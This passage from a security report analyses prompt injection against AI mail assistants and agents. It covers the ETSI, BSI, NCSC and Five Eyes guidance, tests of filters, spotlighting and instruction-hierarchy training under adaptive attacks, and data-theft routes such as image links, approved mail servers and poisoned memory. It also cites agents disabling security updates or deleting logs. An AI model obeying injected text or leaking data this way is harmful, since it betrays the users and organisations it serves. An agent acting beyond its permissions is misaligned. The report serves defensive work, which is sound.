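Provision 5.1.2-6, which amounts to least privilege, is the most likely to limit a successful attack. But the operator decides which functions the system has, and more functions justify more permissions. The provision is also looser than the rule David C endorsed, because it allows the system to hold the same permissions at all times. Under ETSI's wording, the mail assistant can keep its access to company files while it reads a stranger's message, as long as one of its functions requires that access.

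ETSI's guide is much more demanding here. It warns that an attacker can coerce a system that chooses its own actions, and recommends a risk assessment that covers every state the model could be in, including those its designers did not expect. For chatbots with outside connections, it suggests examining what would happen if the model used those connections in the wrong order or for unintended purposes. It also suggests listing all the connections and permissions and asking a security specialist what harm they could do to the organisation. Doing this for the mail assistant would quickly uncover the attack.

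Provision 5.1.3-1.3 requires operators to apply controls to the risks they find, but lets them weigh the cost against their corporate tolerance for risk. Any realistic standard has to allow for cost, but here the operator sets the tolerance, while customers may suffer if a leaked document contains their data.

In its example, the guide rates indirect injection as high risk for a chatbot used in recruitment and low risk for one that summarises internal documentation. The low rating makes sense if trusted staff wrote every document and the chatbot can only display text, but even an internal folder may contain CVs and invoices from outside. A mail assistant also summarises, but strangers write much of what it reads, and it can act on what they write. An operator who gave it the low rating because it "summarises" would leave out controls that the assistant needs.

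The standard only recommends building in a capability for human oversight. If an operator relies on oversight to reduce risk, however, provision 5.1.4-3 requires technical measures that support it, and requires the operator or developer to verify them. In the guide's examples, a person can cancel appointments or office supply orders after a chatbot makes them, because the impact is low to moderate. When the chatbot offers personalised packages to customers, a person approves the offer first, because the legal and reputational risk is high. By this reasoning, an assistant would need approval before sending mail outside the company, because a leak cannot be undone. The guide also warns against interfaces that condition people to click "approve" and recommends measuring how accurately reviewers decide.

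### Testing and logging

The ETSI standard requires developers to test every system they release and operators to test again before deployment. It recommends using independent testers but does not require it. It does not specify which attacks to try, whether testers should adapt them to the system's defences, or what attack success rate is too high. A company could run a dozen published injections, record that three of them worked, and still meet the requirement to test.

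Provision 5.2.5-4.1 comes closer to describing prompt injection, because it recommends checking that a model's outputs do not give people "unintended influence over the system". However, it mentions only operators and end-users. Taken literally, it covers a customer who talks a support chatbot into an unauthorised refund, which is direct injection, but not the outsider who writes the malicious email, which is the indirect kind that the introduction names. ETSI probably did not mean to exclude outsiders, and a sensible tester would include them, but the provision does not recommend it.

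Logging system and user actions is mandatory, but analysing the logs is only recommended. An operator can therefore conform without reading its logs until after a breach, and lose the early warning that David C hoped monitoring would give. A log showing that the assistant opened a file and sent a message might also satisfy the provision's wording without including the email that triggered those actions, so investigators would have to guess the cause.

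Operators and developers also have to write and test incident management and recovery plans. The guide suggests having a way to temporarily switch off a chatbot's automated responses during an injection attack. This would stop the mail assistant from leaking a second document but could not recover the one it had already leaked.

### Could a conforming employer deploy the mail assistant unchanged?

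Suppose an employer wants to keep all of the assistant's original permissions, which let it read every incoming message, search any file the employee can open and send mail to anyone. The employer first documents the business need and the security risks, as provision 5.1.2-1 requires. It states that staff want an assistant that finds documents and answers mail without supervision, so every permission is necessary for that function. Its threat model includes indirect injection. It buys a filter and marks outside mail as untrusted, but decides against having an employee approve each message because that would take too much time.

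Testers then get a few injections past these defences. The employer records the result, judges the remaining risk to be within its tolerance, warns its staff, turns on logging and writes an incident plan. It then deploys the assistant, and the attack described at the start of the report can still be carried out in full.

This employer has probably conformed. Provision 5.1.2-6 ties permissions to the functions that the operator has chosen, whether or not those choices were wise. The employer can therefore meet it even though an assistant that searched one project folder and saved its replies as drafts would need fewer permissions and be nearly as useful. An assessor would have a stronger case in objecting that a system which sends confidential files to a stranger has not withstood an attack. But the standard does not define how to measure "withstand", and the employer could answer that every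 comparable product sometimes fails.

An employer would breach several "shall" provisions if it never considered prompt injection, connected the payroll system because it might be useful later, and didn't tell its staff about a weakness its supplier had disclosed. The standard therefore rules out ignorance and needless permissions, but it allows an informed decision to run a large risk.

### The case for general wording, and against it

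ETSI had good reasons not to prescribe particular defences. EN 304 223 covers AI systems of every kind, including the guide's fraud-detection model, which processes only transaction data and takes no instructions in words. A detailed rule on prompt injection would be irrelevant to it. The guide's intended readers range from large enterprises and government departments to charities and independent developers. They cannot all afford the same protection, but general duties can apply to all of them.

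Defences also change faster than standards do. EN 304 223, which ETSI published in December 2025, cites the 2023 edition of NIST's taxonomy, although the 2025 edition was already available. An outdated reference does little harm, but requiring a particular filter design could do more. Companies would have to keep paying for the filter after attackers had learned to get past it, and might assume it kept them safe.

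However, parts of the ETSI standard are detailed. To counter data poisoning, it requires developers to document where they obtained public training data and how they used it, and recommends recording the address of each scraped page and the date. It also requires developers to publish cryptographic hashes, a kind of digital fingerprint, so that recipients can check that a model's components are genuine. An auditor can verify whether developers have taken these steps. The introduction mentions prompt injection in the same sentence as data poisoning, but the standard has no comparable provision for it, so the need for general wording cannot fully explain the omission.

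General wording also leaves the hardest judgement, what "withstand" should mean for a particular system, to organisations that may be poorly equipped to make it. A bank's security team can make that judgement for its own assistant, but a local council that has bought a chatbot may have to rely on the supplier, who has an interest in saying that the built-in filter is enough. Operators with very different levels of protection can then all claim conformity, and customers who know that a product meets EN 304 223 still know little about how it will handle an email containing injected instructions.

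A provision can leave the choice of technology open and still be specific enough to check. ETSI could have required operators to identify the most harmful action an attacker could cause through untrusted content, and either prevent it with a deterministic control or have a named person accept the risk. This requirement would not favour any product, and the operator of the fraud-detection model could meet it with a brief answer. The employer in the example could still deploy its assistant, but only after a manager accepted in writing that anyone who can email its staff might be able to obtain its confidential files.

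## Filtering inputs and detecting injections

The employer in the ETSI example bought a filter and marked outside mail as untrusted, and a few injections still got through. Both measures are popular because a team can add them to a finished product without restricting what the product does. OWASP recommends both, and ETSI requires developers to sanitise inputs. How much protection each measure gives depends on the assumptions about the attacker behind its design.

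### What BSI recommends

Germany's BSI covers these measures in its November 2025 guide, *Evasion Attacks on LLMs – Countermeasures in Practice*. An evasion attack is malicious input that gets past a model's safeguards while the model is in use, so the term includes jailbreaks as well as prompt injection. The guide is for developers and IT managers in companies and public authorities that run a ready-made model such as GPT. BSI claims only that the measures can make attacks harder or reduce the damage, according to its announcement, quoted in *Germany’s BSI issues guidelines to counter evasion attacks targeting LLMs* (Paganini, 2025).

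Hussain, in *BSI: Guide to Avoiding Evasion Attacks on LLMs*, a post for a cloud-hosting company, lists the measures on four levels:

- The model and its inputs: filters before and after the model, prompts that separate instructions from data with special tokens or tags, and training that makes the model more resistant.
- Data and execution: isolated processes and least privilege.
- Connections to other systems: safer overall designs, and as few permitted actions as possible.
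- The organisation: labels on generated content, traceable decisions and a plan for incidents.

BSI also suggests a baseline to start from. Hussain names three measures from it, none of which is filtering: minimal permitted actions, labelling with traceable reasons, and structured prompts.

BSI says there is currently "no single bullet proof solution", according to The Decoder's *Germany's cybersecurity agency issues new guidelines to protect LLMs from persistent threats*. *Evasion Attacks on LLMs* (2026), a summary on the website of the German crime-prevention congress Deutscher Präventionstag, adds that BSI's list of measures is not exhaustive and that the value of each measure depends heavily on the case. BSI compiled the measures from public sources and checked that tools or software libraries already offer them. This check shows that the measures are available, but not how often they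 stop an attack.

### Block lists

A block list is the simplest filter. Ordinary code first converts each incoming email to a standard form, for example by decoding it, removing invisible characters and changing capitals to lower case. It then compares the text with a list of phrases and patterns from known attacks and holds the email back if it finds a match.

Blocking known injection phrases works against attackers who reuse old wording, as many do. Khodayari and colleagues traced nearly all the injections they found to a few dozen templates, so even a short list would probably stop many of the crude injections on the open web. It does little against someone who rephrases, which is why the NCSC distrusts such lists. Attackers can also put instructions where the filter doesn't look. Hussain mentions metadata and compressed archives. An archive is a problem if the filter skips it and the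 application later unpacks it.

### Trained classifiers and hidden tests

To build a classifier, a developer collects harmless texts and known injections, labels them, and trains a small model to tell them apart. The classifier scores each new email, and the application blocks any that score above a chosen threshold. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested four such products. Three of them (Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and PIGuard) are versions of BERT, an older and much smaller language model, and the fourth is Google's proprietary Model Armor.

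A classifier can catch wording that no list contains, provided it resembles the training examples. But the classifier has only the text to go on, and injections often look like ordinary text out of context, since the same request can be routine from a colleague and an attack from a stranger. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) identifies this as a general failure of existing defences, which judge each piece of incoming text without checking whether the agent is still doing the user's task.

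Other detectors rely on a test that the attacker is not supposed to know about. DataSentinel gives a second model the incoming text, with instructions to ignore it and repeat a secret key. If the model doesn't return the key, the text has presumably diverted it. MELON runs the agent twice, once with the user's real request and once with a neutral request to summarise the same material. A tool call that appears in both runs probably came from the material, since the user's request was present in only one. Both methods assume that an injection that works on the real task will also take effect in the test. An attacker who knows the method can look for wording that works only on the real task.

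### Marking untrusted text

Spotlighting leaves the email in the prompt but marks it as data. In *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) describe three versions they developed at Microsoft. In delimiting, the application puts special symbols before and after the email and uses the system prompt to instruct the model never to obey anything between them. Datamarking replaces every space in the email with an unusual character, so the mark runs through the whole text. Encoding converts the email into a scheme such as base64, which looks like a jumble of letters and digits, and the model has to decode it.

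Hines and colleagues tested delimiting, datamarking and encoding on 1,000 synthetic documents, each containing an injection that told the model to drop its task and return a single keyword. GPT-3.5-Turbo, a model from 2023, followed the injection in roughly 50% to 60% of cases when summarising without protection. Delimiting cut that rate by about half, datamarking cut it to 3.1% and encoding cut it to zero. Datamarking did not measurably reduce performance on ordinary tasks. Encoding reduced the performance of every model tested except GPT-4, the strongest, because the weaker models made decoding mistakes. Hines and colleagues advise against delimiting, since an attacker who learns the system prompt can insert the same symbols and make the marked passage appear to end early.

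Datamarking is harder to forge, but it too works only if the model keeps following the warning in the system prompt, however persuasive the marked text is. The experiment hardly tested this, because all 1,000 injections were variations on one blunt command.

Microsoft's explanation for the results was that the marks give the model a continuous signal of where the text came from. Google's researchers explain them differently. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a version of the defence that inserts a marker every eight characters into an email's sender, subject and body. According to the paper, this worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the injected phrases, which made the model less likely to react to them. If Google's explanation is right, the model has not learned much about whose instructions to follow, and the defence should weaken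 against phrases that still work when broken up. Google expected it to work poorly in some languages for this reason.

### Training models to rank instructions by source

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compares a language-model application to an operating system that runs every program in kernel mode, with full control of the machine. It proposes changing the model itself by ranking the sources of instructions and training the model to defer to the higher-ranked source when two conflict.

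The training data consists of synthetic conversations with conflicting instructions. For example, a user might ask for a summary of an email that contains an order to do something else. Training favours the response that summarises the email and ignores the order, and with enough examples the model tends to do the same with emails it has never seen. The 2024 version of the method trained GPT-3.5 on three levels. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the method to five and penalises more serious violations more heavily.

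A processor enforces an operating system's privileges by refusing a forbidden operation every time, whereas training only makes a model less likely to carry one out. The ranking also depends on correct labels, which the surrounding software supplies. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that models learn to give more weight to anything under a privileged label, so an attacker gains influence when their text is wrongly given one. It cites an attack called ChatInject, in which text returned by a tool contains forged labels. Ordinary code can remove forged labels, but the model may still respond to a plain sentence that claims to come from the developer.

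### A hundred false alarms for ten attacks

Suppose that an employer receives 10,000 emails a day, 10 of them hostile. It buys a detector that catches 99% of hostile emails and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. On an average day the detector flags 9.9 of the 10 hostile emails and 99.9 of the 9,990 harmless ones. The probability that a flagged email is hostile is therefore

$$P(\text{hostile} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{0.99 \times 0.001}{0.99 \times 0.001 + 0.01 \times 0.999} \approx 0.09.$$

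About 100 of the 110 daily alerts are false, and the detector misses one attack roughly every ten days. Most alerts are false because harmless emails outnumber hostile ones by 999 to 1, so even a small error rate on harmless emails produces more alerts than catching nearly every hostile one.

If each alert takes two minutes to check, someone has to spend more than three and a half hours a day on them. The employer could block flagged mail automatically, but would lose about 100 legitimate messages a day, some of them orders or complaints. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but let more attacks through. On the open web, where Khodayari and colleagues measured about eight injected pages per million, the same detector would raise more than 1,200 false alarms for every real injection.

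Errors are also unlikely to be spread evenly across types of requests. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, compared the filters on several platforms and found that they often flagged harmless requests as threats, especially requests to review code. A filter might therefore flag far more than 1% of a software company's harmless traffic.

The estimate of one missed attack every ten days assumes that hostile emails resemble a random sample of those in the vendor's test set, where the 99% figure was measured. But attackers can keep rewording an email until it gets past the detector, just as they can with the model itself, and then send the successful version to every employee. If the next day's ten hostile emails are all copies of it, the detector misses all ten and still raises its hundred false alarms.

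The attacker also doesn't have to practise on the employer's system, because anyone can download some of the detectors or buy access to the others. *Bypassing LLM Guardrails* (Hackett, Birch et al., 2025) showed that attackers can use an open model to work out which words matter most, and so improve their attacks on a detector whose workings they cannot see. Because this practice happens elsewhere, the employer's logs may contain only the attempt that succeeded.

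### What happened when attackers adapted

Nasr and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tested 12 published defences in this way. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero, typically against a fixed set of old attacks or a generic automated attack with a small budget. Ten of the defences deal mainly with prompt injection and two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, with jailbreaking.

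In each attack, the attacker repeatedly proposed some text, observed how the defended system responded, and revised the most promising attempts. In the search attack, a language model revised the text. Another attack used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model on its successes and failures. A third used gradients, which show how small changes to the input affect the output but require access to the model's internals. For the human attack, more than 500 people entered an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

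Eight of the defences could be compared on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office and travel tasks while reading material that contains an injection. The table shows the seven that Nasr and colleagues added to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The fixed attack is a template that comes with the benchmark, and the search attack could use up to 800 queries per scenario. The success rate is the share of scenarios in which the attack succeeded. The median number of queries excludes scenarios in which the search failed.

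| Defence | Fixed attack | Search attack | Median queries | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Repeating the user's request | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

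Even before the attacker adapted, PromptGuard and Model Armor hardly reduced the success of a template that has been public since 2024. PIGuard and MELON stopped it completely, but the search attack still beat them in most scenarios. PIGuard also nearly halved the number of tasks that the agent completed.

The remaining defences did no better. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, had a reported attack success rate of 2%, but the search attack succeeded 96% of the time. StruQ, which also trains a model to keep instructions and data apart, failed in every case tested, often because the attacking text imitated a system prompt. The attack on Data Sentinel got past the detector and redirected the model to another task every time. Attack success rates were 98% against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers.

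People did even better, with at least one participant succeeding in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attack attempted, compared with 69% for the search. This comparison favours the humans because it pools all their efforts but gives the search only one run. Of the three participants who tried all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

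These results are damaging, but they have limits. The search attack received the detectors' confidence scores, which a stranger sending email would not normally see. Nasr and colleagues defend this choice on the usual security principle that a defence should hold against someone who knows how it works. They mention only delimiter tokens when describing spotlighting, so they seem to have tested the version that Hines and colleagues had already advised against. The results are therefore weaker evidence about datamarking and encoding. The results also depended on the model. On GPT-5 Mini, spotlighting reduced the search attack's success from 75% to 47%, and PIGuard reduced it to 49%. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would overcome this, but they did not show it.

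### Replications and replies since then

Later tests mostly found an effect in the same direction, though its size varies. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* compared the most successful fixed and adaptive attacks against each of several defences. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the average success rate rose from 21.7% for fixed attacks to 41.8% for adaptive ones. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, which had done well against fixed attacks. These rates are far below those Nasr and colleagues reported, but still too high for an employer to rely on these defences.

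*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that used more than 20,000 attacks to try to extract secrets from nine defended set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Ordinary code that checked the model's output was the only defence that held, and it let no secret through in 15,000 attacks. Checking output for a known secret is much easier than classifying a stranger's email as malicious.

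Training has improved the most. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) ran 16 attacking agents at once against Google's models and let the agents share notes. The agents tried to trigger harmless tool calls unrelated to the user's task, so the test measured whether a model respects the source of an instruction, separately from whether it recognises danger. With Google's external filters switched off, three weaker attacking models never succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon in 100 scenarios with 150 queries each. Argon itself succeeded as the attacker in 13 scenarios, and in 34 with the full budget of 320 queries, so testing with only the weaker models would have missed these vulnerabilities.

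Kurakin and colleagues also attacked a Google model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, with its external defences switched on. Their attack succeeded in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios, using up to 25 queries, while an older public attack succeeded in 2. These low figures are encouraging for filters, but this test used a different attacker, a much smaller budget and openly malicious goals, so we can't tell from it how much the filters contributed.

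Some developers of detectors accept the results and propose combining methods. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that Zhan and colleagues broke eight defences against indirect injection in an earlier study, with a success rate above 50% against each. It concludes that improving a single detector brings diminishing returns, and that detectors based on unrelated signals are harder to fool together. This is plausible, because if an email has to pass every check, adding one cannot make the attacker's job easier. How much harder the job becomes depends on whether the checks fail on different emails, and Nasr and colleagues still got past several detectors combined. False alarms also accumulate. If any one detector could raise an alert, seven independent detectors that each flag 1% of harmless mail would together flag about 680 emails a day in the example.

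### Whether a standard should require a filter

Nasr and colleagues call detectors "useful—but limited", because they are easy to install and block some unsophisticated attacks. That helps because most injections on the open web are crude. Filters can also slow down a skilled attacker. Adding PIGuard to Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the median number of queries from 13 to 46, and the search failed in 29% of scenarios. But 46 automated queries take little effort, and the attacker needs to run them only once for each wording, while the employer has to deal with false alarms every day.

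The human competition gave mixed evidence on how much harder these defences make attacks. In one MELON challenge, the share of successful submissions against a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 11.1% to 0.4%. In a PromptGuard challenge with Gemini 2.5 Flash, it rose from 9.3% to 23.8%. PromptGuard surely did not help the attackers. Participants chose how often to submit and learned as they went, so these percentages are a poor measure of what a defence adds.

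A filter's alerts could be more useful than its blocking. An attacker who practises on the live system may trigger dozens of alerts before finding a wording that passes, and an employer that notices them can block the sender or suspend the assistant. But someone has to read the alerts, and in the example nine out of ten are false. Grouping alerts by sender or similar wording would help, since one attacker's failed attempts probably have more in common than unrelated false alarms do. Grouping would not help against an attacker who practised elsewhere.

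A standard can reasonably require detection where a system reads a large volume of outside text, the operator has measured the false alarms on its own traffic, and a named team handles the alerts. Marking untrusted text, as spotlighting does, is easier to justify as a general recommendation because it raises no alerts and often has little effect on task completion. In the AgentDojo tests, spotlighting did not reduce the number of tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5 Mini completed, but it gave Gemini almost no protection. On Llama-3.3 70B, an open model, it reduced the share of tasks completed from 57% to 39%, so an operator should measure the effect on its own model before adopting it.

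Requiring only that operators have a filter would achieve little. An operator could comply by using PromptGuard, which reduced the fixed attack's success rate on Gemini 2.5 Pro only from 30% to 26%. The requirement should at least make operators report how the filter performs against an adaptive attacker, and should not let them use the filter to justify giving the model wider permissions. Automatic blocking should stay optional. A crisis helpline that cannot accept losing one harmless message in a hundred would do better to log suspicious messages, let them through, and prevent the model from doing anything dangerous with them.

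## Limiting what an injected model can do

Because filters and training let some attacks through, the NCSC, BSI and OWASP all advise developers to plan for a model that is already following an attacker's instructions. Developers assume that the attacker chooses every tool call, then work out what damage the surrounding software would still allow. This damage, called the blast radius, does not depend on how the attacker words an email, because file systems and mail servers allow or block actions based on permissions.

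Some arithmetic shows why this approach is attractive. Suppose each malicious email succeeds with probability $p$, the attempts are independent, and the first success does all the damage, $D$. The expected loss from $n$ emails is

$$\left[1-(1-p)^n\right] D.$$

If $p$ is 1% and the attacker sends 500 emails, the bracketed term is 99.3%. A filter that halves $p$ lowers it only to 91.8%. Tighter permissions that halve $D$ halve the expected loss, however many emails the attacker sends.

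### The mail assistant under tighter permissions

Suppose the mail assistant can also edit the employee's files, open web links and run small programs to process attachments. The employer adds five restrictions. The last is a sandbox, a closed environment that controls which local and network resources the assistant can reach.

| Restriction added | Attack that disappears | Useful function lost |
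|---|---|---|
| Read-only access to files | An email makes the assistant delete or alter documents | Updating spreadsheets and filing attachments |
| A fixed list of recipients | The assistant mails a document to the attacker's address | Replying to new customers |
| Credentials that expire after each task | An attacker who stole a credential uses it days later | Unattended jobs that outlast the credential |
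| No outbound web traffic | The assistant opens a web address that has a document's text inside it | Following links and looking up current information |
| A sandbox | An attacker's program reads other files on the machine or attacks the office network | Working with programs and files on the employee's computer |

Read-only access does not prevent the data theft described at the start of the report. *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026), a post for a technology consultancy, explains that an agent can leak data without write access if it can see private information, read outside content and make outbound connections. An injection can make the agent put the private data into the next web address it visits. Fetching a page can also trigger an action on the site, such as a password reset.

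The recipient list works only if ordinary code in the mail tool enforces it, and its value depends on who is on it. A list of everyone the employee has ever written to would include any attacker who once got a reply. Even if the list were restricted to colleagues, an attacker could make the assistant email the finance department from the employee's account and ask it to pay an invoice. The employer could prevent this by letting the assistant save drafts but not send them, though this would also end all automatic replies.

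Expiring credentials help least against the original attack, which finishes within a single task while the credential is still valid. The block on web traffic also has a gap, because it does not cover the employee's own browser. If the assistant's summary contains an image whose address includes stolen text, the browser may fetch the image and leak the text. Preventing this requires a check on the assistant's output.

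With all five restrictions in place, the attacker can still influence the summary. A malicious email might add a false claim to it that a supplier has changed its bank details, and the employee might then pay the wrong account. The only permission the employer could still remove is the one that lets the assistant summarise.

### Three rules about combinations

Reviewing every permission like this takes time, so people have proposed simpler rules about which abilities an agent should not combine.

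Willison's "lethal trifecta", from June 2025, consists of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can steal data from an agent that has all three, and removing any one of them prevents the theft. The mail assistant has all three, and it has to read strangers' mail, so the company using it must remove either its access to company files or its ability to send messages.

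This is a good test for data theft if the employer counts every form of external communication, including calendar invitations and link previews, which can carry data out just as email can. But it doesn't cover other harms. An assistant with no access to private data could still send the fraudulent payment request to the finance department.

Under Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", published in October 2025, an agent should have at most two of three properties within one session: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should run under supervision, such as human approval. Meta's diagram first labelled each pair of properties "safe". Simon Willison objected that an agent that reads untrusted content and can change things may do harm even without private data. A member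 of Meta's team replied that such an agent should have no access to sensitive systems, and Meta changed the label to "lower risk".

The reply is reasonable, but it makes the rule depend on what an operator considers sensitive. An employer that thinks only of confidential files will approve an assistant that can send payment requests. The pair that excludes the power to act also has a weakness, because an agent that reads strangers' mail and private files can still mislead its user. The rule can also fail across sessions. If the assistant reads a malicious email in one session and saves a note to its memory, a later session with access to files and outgoing mail may load that note. Each session appears to comply unless the operator treats the agent's memory as untrusted.

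The strictest rule is the one David C endorsed for the NCSC, which lowers a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. If $P(a)$ is the set of actions that party $a$ may take, a model whose prompt contains text from parties $a_1, \dots, a_k$ may take only the actions in

$$P(a_1) \cap P(a_2) \cap \dots \cap P(a_k).$$

When a prompt contains the employee's request and an outsider's email, the intersection of their permissions is whatever the outsider could already do, which is little more than writing to the employee. This prevents both the theft and the payment request, and nobody has to decide which systems are sensitive.

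This rule makes the assistant much less useful. After reading a morning's mail from ten senders, it has almost no privileges, so it can summarise the messages but not act on them. The software also has to identify who wrote each passage, which is hard when a colleague forwards a stranger's message or pastes part of it into a report. The restriction must cover any note or draft the model derives from the text. The rule doesn't protect against an author with wide privileges, such as a dishonest manager or someone who has taken over a manager's account.

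### The Five Eyes guidance

Over several years, governments have moved towards limiting the damage prompt injection can do. In November 2023, cyber security agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) and other countries issued *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which advised developers to restrict the actions a model can trigger. *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, from April 2024, was for organisations that run a model someone else has built. It dealt mainly with securing the surrounding systems and protecting the model from theft, and mentioned prompt injection as one of the malicious inputs that validation should reduce.

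The alliance's first guidance specifically on agents followed on 1 May 2026. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written with agencies from the other four countries, sorts the risks into five categories:

- Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than it needs. In the agencies' scenario, an attacker compromises a minor tool used by a procurement agent, inherits the agent's privileges, and changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because the agent's own identity is on every action.
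- Design and configuration risks include checking permissions only once, at start-up, so that an attacker can exploit an outdated approval, and poor separation between agents.
- Behaviour risks cover agents that act unexpectedly, with or without an attacker. An agent with the goal of maximising uptime might disable security updates to avoid restarts.
- Structural risks come from connections between agents, tools and outside services, through which one failure or one malicious tool can affect the rest.
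- Accountability risks arise when long chains of decisions and scattered logs make it hard to establish what caused an action.

The guidance gives prompt injection no category of its own. The agencies list it among the weaknesses that agents inherit from language models, giving the example of a phishing email that causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware, and list it again under behaviour risks. They recommend filters for injections but say that input controls can only "partially mitigate" common risks. CyberScoop, reporting on the guidance, added its own observation that some companies admit the problem may never be solved, but the agencies do not say that it is impossible to fix.

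Under the guidance, organisations should limit an agent to the minimum access its task requires, issue credentials for high-impact actions only when they are needed, and use a central service to recheck authorisation for every request. Agents should not be able to change their own privileges. Each agent should have its own identity, backed by cryptographic keys, and the organisation should refuse access to any agent or key not listed in a trusted registry.

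Strong identities prevent an attacker from impersonating the mail assistant, but an injection does not require impersonation. The real assistant sends the stolen document using its own valid key, and the central service confirms that it has permission to send mail. Checking each request helps against injection only if the check considers more than the agent's identity, such as whose text is in the prompt or whether the recipient is new. A separate identity is still useful because it allows the assistant to have narrower permissions than the employee and lets investigators distinguish the assistant's actions from the employee's.

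To isolate agents, the agencies recommend putting high-risk agents in separate domains and denying agents write access to logs. In another of their scenarios, a company gives an agent broad write access so that it can install software updates. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. No data leaves the company, so checking for the lethal trifecta would not reveal the danger. David C's rule would block the deletion, because the insider was not in the IT group allowed to modify those logs.

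The agencies recommend monitoring tool calls, memory and privilege changes as well as inputs and outputs, with several independent systems checking the agent's reports against the logs. They also want a way to roll an agent back to an earlier version known to behave well. They admit that the logs can be huge and repetitive, which makes useful signals hard to extract.

The guidance is not legally binding, as the law firm Mayer Brown notes in a summary on Mondaq that counts more than 100 recommendations. The agencies do not rank the recommendations by how well they work against a hijacked agent, so an operator could start with explicit "do-not-do" rules in the agent's instructions, which an injection may override, and leave per-request authorisation for later. The agencies are firmer in their broader advice that operators should never give an agent broad or unrestricted access, should use agents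 only for low-risk tasks, and should have a person approve high-impact actions.

### How much access agents have in practice

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners write that organisations often grant overly broad permissions at the design stage. Their examples are a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. They give no figures for how common this is. The rise of Excessive Agency in OWASP's 2026 list offers some indirect support for their claim, but a ranking does not measure how much access a typical agent has.

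The number of permissions an agent has is an incomplete measure of the harm it could do if injected. An agent with read access to 50 public databases may be harmless, while one whose only permission is to send mail as the chief executive is not. An operator would learn more by comparing the permissions it granted with those the agent used over a month, then asking what an attacker could do with the unused ones. Removing the unused permissions has little effect on the agent's everyday usefulness, though some may be needed for rare tasks such as closing the annual accounts.

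### The NCSC's interim advice on agents

In its summary of the May guidance, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, the NCSC told organisations to "plan for failure". It published more practical advice on 20 August 2026. According to Mascellino (2026), in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, this advice followed several incidents in which AI models took unsanctioned actions, and formal guidance will eventually replace it. The advice was therefore a response to misbehaviour in general, not just injection. Most of the controls apply to both, because blocking a connection works whatever the agent's reason for trying it.

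Organisations should first decide how much autonomy an agent needs, without relying on the model's internal safeguards, and then put the agent in a sandbox. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* and Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* report that agents should always be sandboxed, while Mascellino limits this advice to higher-risk deployments.

The NCSC grades network restrictions on four levels, which Heaton sets out:

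1. The agent has unrestricted internet access.
2. It can reach only an approved list of destinations.
3. It can reach only the service that runs the model.
4. It has no external access, and the model runs inside the sandbox.

A similar scale for computing runs from an agent that shares a machine with other work to one that runs on dedicated hardware. For networks, the recommended starting point is to deny all connections and then allow those the task requires.

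A mail assistant that uses online services has to reach its mail server and file store, so level 2 is the strictest level it can use. An approved list blocks web addresses the attacker controls, but the agent can still leak a document through an approved mail server, which will deliver it to anyone, or through an approved file-sharing site where the attacker has an account. Heaton's claim that an approved list closes the route by which a read-only agent leaks data is therefore only partly true. The network list also needs to be combined with controls specific to each service, such as the recipient list in the mail tool. The NCSC suggests proxies, which relay and inspect an agent's traffic and can hold unusual communications for manual approval.

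Proxies can also handle credentials. The NCSC counts every key, access grant and logged-in session available to an agent as part of the agent's blast radius. Where possible, a proxy should add the credential to each request after the request leaves the agent, so that the agent never sees the credential. An attacker who controls the model then cannot make it reveal the credential, but can still make requests through the proxy while the session lasts.

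The NCSC goes further than the ETSI standard on logging. Turner lists transcripts of the agent's activity, access logs, proxy records and network traffic, all protected from alteration where possible. Investigators could use a full transcript to find the email that made the assistant open a confidential file. The transcripts would also contain confidential mail, so the employer has to control access to them as carefully as to the mailboxes. The NCSC also suggests running early experiments during office hours, when people are watching, and extending them to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective.

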